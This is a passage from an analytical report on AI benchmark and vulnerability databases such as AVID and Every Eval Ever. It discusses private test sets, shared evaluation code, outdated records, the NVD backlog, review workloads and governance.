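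These ratings would help a user spot missing code or an unresponsive maintainer, but they are much less useful for detecting a fault like the one in SWE-bench Verified. Only one of the 14 design criteria covers whether the developers validated the automatic scoring. A benchmark that failed it completely would lose about 1 point (15/14) from its design score. The team deliberately did not rate whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, because experts in each subject would have to judge that.

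Ratings also go out of date. BetterBench publishes its ratings in a "living database", where anyone can suggest a benchmark or leave feedback. It promises updates "over time" but gives no schedule, so a correction may depend on a user noticing that something has changed. A short label with a date and a reason, such as "tests reject correct answers, February 2026", would be easier to keep current than 46 scores and would probably help more people.

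### Private test sets

OpenAI responds to leakage by having experts write new tests in private. This makes the questions harder for developers to train on, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. OpenAI reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark, against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but according to Ganhotra it disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or how they had been checked. Outsiders could not tell if a third of the tasks had tests as narrow as the one for get_annotation.

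Private tests are also hard to keep secret, because anyone who runs one on a model through an API has to send the questions to the model's provider. Abbas and colleagues add that owners of private tests each restrict access in their own way, which makes it difficult for inspect_evals to get results on them. They suggest a single trusted procedure for storing and using such tests, but have not built one.

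Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 56 public benchmarks and 4 private ones, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. However, four private benchmarks are too few to show whether secrecy reduces saturation. If two of them were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%. The result also provides little evidence about whether private questions stay out of training data, because saturation is a different problem from leakage.

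Public benchmarks have weaker protection. Authors can encrypt the questions or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets willing developers find the benchmark and remove it from their training data. Authors can also replace the questions regularly, but this makes old and new scores harder to compare.

For a public database of failures, the best compromise is probably to publish the code, the scoring rules and a large sample of the questions, and to keep the rest private. A model that did much better on the public questions than on similar private ones would then be suspect. Someone independent of both the database's authors and the model developers should check the private questions, since the public cannot.

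### When everyone runs the same code

Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection can spread a mistake to everyone who uses it. This is a realistic danger for inspect_evals, because the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the project's code. An undetected error in that code could have made the same model look less capable to two governments, and each would have seen the other's result as confirmation.

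The usual reply is that more people will find the errors in shared code. When the UK AI Security Institute launched the collection, it complained that organisations were writing their own versions of the same benchmarks, which duplicated work and left each version without outside review. Users do correct shared code. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, found several faults in the evaluation framework Harbor while running SWE-Bench Pro, and contributed the fixes.

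But users have to report the problems they find. In 2025, government staff told Arcadia Impact that they did not fully trust the benchmarks in inspect_evals and ran their own quality checks. Several teams were therefore checking the same code, and one team's checks helped the others only if it reported the results to the maintainers.

Having more readers also doesn't replace having a second program. If everyone had used lm-eval-harness to run MMLU, nobody would have had a reason to question LLaMA's low score. For tests that governments rely on before a model's release, it would probably be worth paying a separate team to write its own version from the original paper and run it on at least a sample of the questions.

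## Keeping the database current as models change and reports multiply

Even a correct score from correct code describes only one version of a model. Developers change their models and programmers fix flaws, so a record that was true when written can later mislead. Maintainers therefore have to keep old records up to date as well as add new ones, and most of these projects have few people to do either.

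### How a true record becomes misleading

An API model can change while its name stays the same, which is a risk for records such as AVID's BBQ report on gpt-5-nano. Some names, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, include a date, but Batzner and colleagues point out in their guide for contributors that others, such as gemini-2.5-pro, do not.

Once a provider withdraws a model version, developers can no longer use it or outsiders repeat the test, even if the record gives the model's dated name. The record is then accurate only as history.

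An open-weight model's files can stay the same while the model people use changes. Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905 passed 23 of 25 toxicity attempts, but a version that a developer trains further on her shop's customer emails may do better or worse. Running the same files through another provider can also change a model's answers, as it probably did for Pythia, whose answers were blank in HELM's published results but not in the rerun.

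When programmers fix a flaw, the old record makes the product look worse than it is. A reader can guess from the title of AVID-2026-R0246, "OpenClaw hardened cron webhook delivery against SSRF", that newer versions are safe, but most titles don't mention a fix. Jailbreak reports are harder to keep current, because one report from 0DIN often covers several companies' models. If only one company blocks the jailbreak, the report is out of date for that company's model but still current for the rest. A single "fixed" label would be wrong, so each affected model needs its own status.

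An outdated good result is probably more dangerous than an outdated bad one. A developer who reads about a failure is likely to test for it or choose another model, but one who sees a pass may skip the test.

### Which fields would help

A reader could spot most of these problems if every record gave the exact model version, the test date, the current status of the failure and the date of the last recheck. The table compares the Every Eval Ever format with the main fields in AVID's older documentation and the dates on AVID's public list.

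| Information | AVID | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | No separate field, but a reporter can put it in the name | Only as part of the model's identifier; software that runs a model locally has its own version field |
| Date of the test | Only the date reported | Optional |
| Status | None | Proposed labels for superseded, retracted and disputed records, but none for fixed failures or withdrawn models |
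| Last recheck | None | None |

Every Eval Ever requires only one date, the record's creation date. The example record for LLaMA 65B shown earlier is dated May 2026, although Hugging Face published the score in 2023. An analyst who sorted records by this date would put LLaMA's score among the results for 2026 models.

Software can sometimes recover a missing model version. Inspect AI's logs can include the model name the provider returned with each answer, and Every Eval Ever's converter uses that name when available. In one example from Batzner and colleagues, the evaluator asked for gpt-4o-mini through Microsoft's Azure service, and the converter recorded gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18. AVID's BBQ runs also used Inspect AI, so AVID may be able to find the missing version of gpt-5-nano in its own logs.

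### What happened at the National Vulnerability Database

The NVD receives reports faster than people can process them, so on 15 April 2026 NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to add details to every CVE. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than a year before.

NIST added details to nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but it could not clear a backlog that began in early 2024. On the day of the announcement, NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, "Our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

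The NVD still lists every CVE, but several things have changed:

- NIST adds details first to CVEs that meet its priority criteria. It labels the others "Lowest Priority" and does not schedule them for immediate work.
- It moved all backlogged CVEs that the NVD had published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category.
- It no longer routinely gives its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the CVE has already provided one.
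- It reanalyses a modified CVE only if it knows that the change materially affects the details it added.

Users can email NIST to ask for an exception to most of these rules. The backlog never included anything on the government's list of flaws that attackers already exploit, because NIST has always handled those first.

This matters to AVID because one of its import tools copies CVE details from the NVD. All 93 CVE reports on AVID's list of 23 March 2026 are dated before 1 March, so any that still lacked NIST's details in mid-April are probably now "Not Scheduled". A flaw without a severity score may still be harmful, since NIST says that CVEs outside its priority groups may significantly affect the systems that have them.

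An AI database that imports CVEs should record who assigned each severity score. The score may now come from the company whose product has the flaw, and that company has an interest in a low score. The database should also fetch each entry again periodically to pick up details that NIST or the submitter adds later.

NIST's output in 2025 averaged about 800 CVEs a week. AVID, a much smaller organisation, lists 430 reports dated in the eight days from 10 to 17 March 2026, nearly half that rate. But 423 of them came from garak scans of five models and the other seven came from benchmark runs, so the two rates are a poor basis for comparing how much work people did.

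AVID can also choose what to import, while the NVD has to list every CVE that arrives. But a CVE has usually had some checking before NIST sees it, while AVID's reviewers may have to work out for themselves whether a jailbreak succeeds often enough to matter. The NVD's experience is good evidence that a large increase in output may not clear a growing queue, but it doesn't show how quickly volunteers can review AI reports.

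### A backlog example

A small calculation shows how automatic imports move the bottleneck from writing reports to reviewing them. The 88 reports per scan match most of AVID's garak scans, but the other numbers are assumptions:

- People write 10 reports a week by hand, at 45 minutes each.
- A reviewer needs 15 minutes to check a report.
- Volunteers have 12 hours a week for reviewing, which is enough for 48 reports.
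- After the database introduces automatic imports, it also receives five garak scans a week, or 440 reports.

The backlog grows each week by

arrivals − (60 × review hours / minutes per report)

If the result is negative, the backlog shrinks or there is none.

| Situation | Reports arriving per week | Review hours needed | Review hours available | Weekly growth of the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
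| Handwritten reports only | 10 | 2.5 | 12 | 0 |
| With imports, every report checked | 450 | 112.5 | 12 | 402 |
| The same, with twice the volunteer time | 450 | 112.5 | 24 | 354 |
| With imports, each scan checked as a batch | 450 | 10 | 12 | 0 |

Without imports, writing reports takes 7.5 hours a week and reviewing them takes 2.5, so the database could grow faster if writing were easier. Importing scans with a converter removes nearly all the writing for them but none of the reviewing. After four weeks of imports, 1,608 reports would be waiting for review, and doubling the volunteers' hours would barely slow the backlog's growth. Even if imports stopped after those four weeks, the volunteers would need about 42 weeks to clear the backlog, because handwritten reports would keep arriving.

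Checking each scan as a batch would work much better. The 88 reports share a model, a software version and a set of options, so a reviewer can check these once. If that takes an hour and she then spends three minutes on each of 10 randomly chosen reports, a scan takes 90 minutes. Five scans take 7.5 hours, which leaves enough time for the handwritten reports.

Batch checking will catch a converter error that affects every report, but it can easily miss a rarer one. If five of the 88 reports are wrong, a random sample of 10 has a 54% chance of containing none of them. That risk seems acceptable for garak results, since anyone can rerun the probe on an open-weight model. Batch checking would work poorly for reports that a language model drafted from web pages, because each draft can contain a different mistake.

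Reviewers need to know how each record was produced. GCVE's *AI-Assisted Vulnerability Information Annotation* (2026) offers a way to label vulnerability records that were created, enriched or analysed with AI or other automatic tools. AVID could use such labels to send AI-written drafts to a person and check scanner output in batches.

The example leaves out the time needed to recheck old records. At 450 new reports a week, the database would hold 23,400 after a year. Spending five minutes a year rechecking each one would take 37.5 hours a week, three times the hours the volunteers have. They could not keep the database current by hand, even with perfect batch review.

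Software could do part of the work of keeping records current if they included exact model versions. It could compare each version with the provider's list of available models and flag records of withdrawn ones. It could also rerun tests that take little compute when a new version appears. People would then need to check only the records where something had changed, and could start with the most widely used models.

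### Correcting and retracting records

In Every Eval Ever, nobody may rewrite a record after the project has accepted it, because earlier analyses may depend on it. Batzner and colleagues propose other ways to deal with mistakes:

- **Correction:** for a minor error, such as a typo in a model's name, a contributor adds a new record. The old record gets a pointer to the new one, and the new one points back.
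- **Retraction:** if somebody submitted a record by mistake or relied on faulty data, the maintainers mark it as retracted and give a short reason. They don't delete it.
- **Dispute:** if people disagree about a record and its details can't settle the matter, the maintainers mark it as disputed and link to the discussion.

In one example, a contributor copies an agent's score from a leaderboard. The agent's developers object that the leaderboard used an outdated harness. Another contributor replies that the score was the public result at the time. The maintainers keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to submit a new result.

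Keeping superseded records lets researchers reproduce old analyses, but everyone else has to filter those records out. Suppose a contributor enters LLaMA's 48.8% as 88.4% and later corrects it. A program that ignores the pointer linking the two records will count both and report an average of 68.6%. Someone who downloaded the data before the correction won't have the pointer. A website for developers should therefore hide superseded and retracted records unless the reader asks for them.

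Batzner and colleagues had not yet had to apply these rules to a dispute. The database holds more than 200,000 results, many of them copied from papers, so the lack of disputes probably means that few people have checked the records closely.

AVID handles its older records much more simply. A note on its database page marks entries from before 2025 as legacy records, which covers eight reports and all of the vulnerability records. This is a reasonable way to treat the record of the Uber crash, which no longer fits the database's subject.

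The note doesn't reliably show whether a record is still accurate, though. AVID-2023-R0001, on ChatGPT's trouble with instructions about words, would fit the new scope, but it may no longer be accurate because OpenAI has replaced the model behind ChatGPT many times since January 2023. The 2025 reports on gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18 are not legacy records, although that version is now more than two years old.

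AVID's list also has unexplained gaps. Ten report numbers are missing from the 2025 sequence and two from the 2026 sequence. In 2025, the reports on each model cover five or six benchmarks, and then the list skips three or four numbers. AVID may have reserved these numbers for tests it never published, or it may have removed the reports later. Someone who had cited a removed report would need to know which had happened. AVID could solve this by publishing a short page explaining each missing number.

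According to *Datamodels*, part of AVID's older documentation, the project's software could turn a report into a new vulnerability record but could not add a report to an existing one. After a retest of bert-base-uncased, for example, someone would have to add the result to the existing record by hand.

### Who decides, who works and who pays

Every Eval Ever has written rules about who makes decisions. Maintainers handle routine matters, such as accepting a record that has passed validation. A larger change, such as one that makes old software incompatible with the format, first goes through a public proposal and discussion. The maintainers then try to reach a consensus. If they can't, they decide by majority and record the dissenting views. Contributors can become maintainers after several contributions, if the community accepts them.

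The maintainers also contribute results and have the final word on disputes. The published rules do not require a maintainer to step aside when a dispute is about her own result or her employer's. This may become important, since the project's authors include people at IBM, Meta, Cisco and Hugging Face.

Batzner and colleagues describe evaluation infrastructure as a public good that everyone needs but nobody has enough reason to build alone. Much of the reward for contributing is academic credit, and people who contribute substantially to a release become co-authors of its paper. Co-authorship is a good way to attract new data and converters, but it may be less effective at getting people to recheck old scores, which is tedious and less likely to look like a substantial contribution.

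AVID belongs to the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance and seems to rely largely on volunteers. Its Hugging Face page lists 13 team members, but not how many are active. The team reviews submissions, but AVID's public descriptions don't cover how it settles disagreements.

Brown Institute's *AVID*, a project page at Columbia University, describes a 2023–2024 project meant to address this. It lists plans for a community-led editorial process and taxonomy, a governance structure that lets people take part, and workshops and user studies. The page names Borhane Blili-Hamelin as the team but gives no results.

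AVID itself shows little sign of the project's outcome. Majumdar's 2026 announcement mentions neither a community-led editorial process nor a new governance structure. AVID does let organisations bring their own taxonomies, but that differs from having a community write a single taxonomy together. The project may still have influenced how the team works, or produced workshops and studies that Majumdar had no reason to mention in the announcement.

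### Did AVID keep its promise of frequent releases?

In the same announcement, Majumdar promised a new release every one to two weeks. By 23 March 2026, AVID had added 430 reports beyond the 277 in the announcement. The new reports are dated 10, 11, 16 and 17 March. If AVID published them soon after those dates, it kept to the schedule for the first few weeks.

This is weak evidence about the rest of the year. The list also gives the date each failure was reported, not the date AVID published it, so it can't show how many releases there were. A public log of releases would let anyone check the number.

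AVID's history is a reason for caution. When it opened in 2023, Majumdar also promised that it would expand quickly, but no report has a 2024 number, and all 25 reports from 2025 are dated either 17 January or 26 May. The new import tools make frequent releases easier, but AVID could meet the schedule by scanning one more model every fortnight, without anyone looking at the older records.

### What survives when a resource stops

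Projects like these can also end, even when they are popular and a large company pays for them. Hugging Face retired its Open LLM Leaderboard in March 2025. Meta closed Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code and ranked models by benchmark, in July 2025.

Many of the leaderboard's results are preserved in Every Eval Ever, which has a converter for the leaderboard's second version. Batzner and colleagues count 27,444 results from Hugging Face. The leaderboard used six benchmarks, and 27,444 is exactly six times 4,574, so the database probably has a full set of scores for 4,574 models. The converter also keeps each model's architecture, numerical precision and number of parameters where the leaderboard provided them.

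The main attraction of Hugging Face's leaderboard was that every model was tested in the same way. A developer can still compare two models from 2024, but can't compare either with a model from 2026 unless somebody runs the old tests on the newer one with the same settings.

Papers with Code had offered its data, including its tables of benchmark results, as free downloads, and people outside Meta kept copies. The copies preserve the scores but not the community that added new ones and corrected mistakes, so existing errors will stay in every copy unless someone takes over the editing.

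The security company Robust Intelligence launched the AI Risk Database in 2023 to collect information on the risks of publicly available models, and MITRE joined the project later that year. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and it is unclear whether anyone still updates the database.

AVID and Every Eval Ever could make it easier for somebody else to continue their work if the current maintainers stopped. Every Eval Ever stores its records as ordinary files that anyone can download, but it depends on one company, Hugging Face, to host them. AVID accepts records through GitHub, but its Hugging Face page lists no public datasets. Both projects could deposit a complete, dated copy with an independent archive a few times a year, including retracted records and the reasons for retracting them. This would take much less work than keeping every record current.
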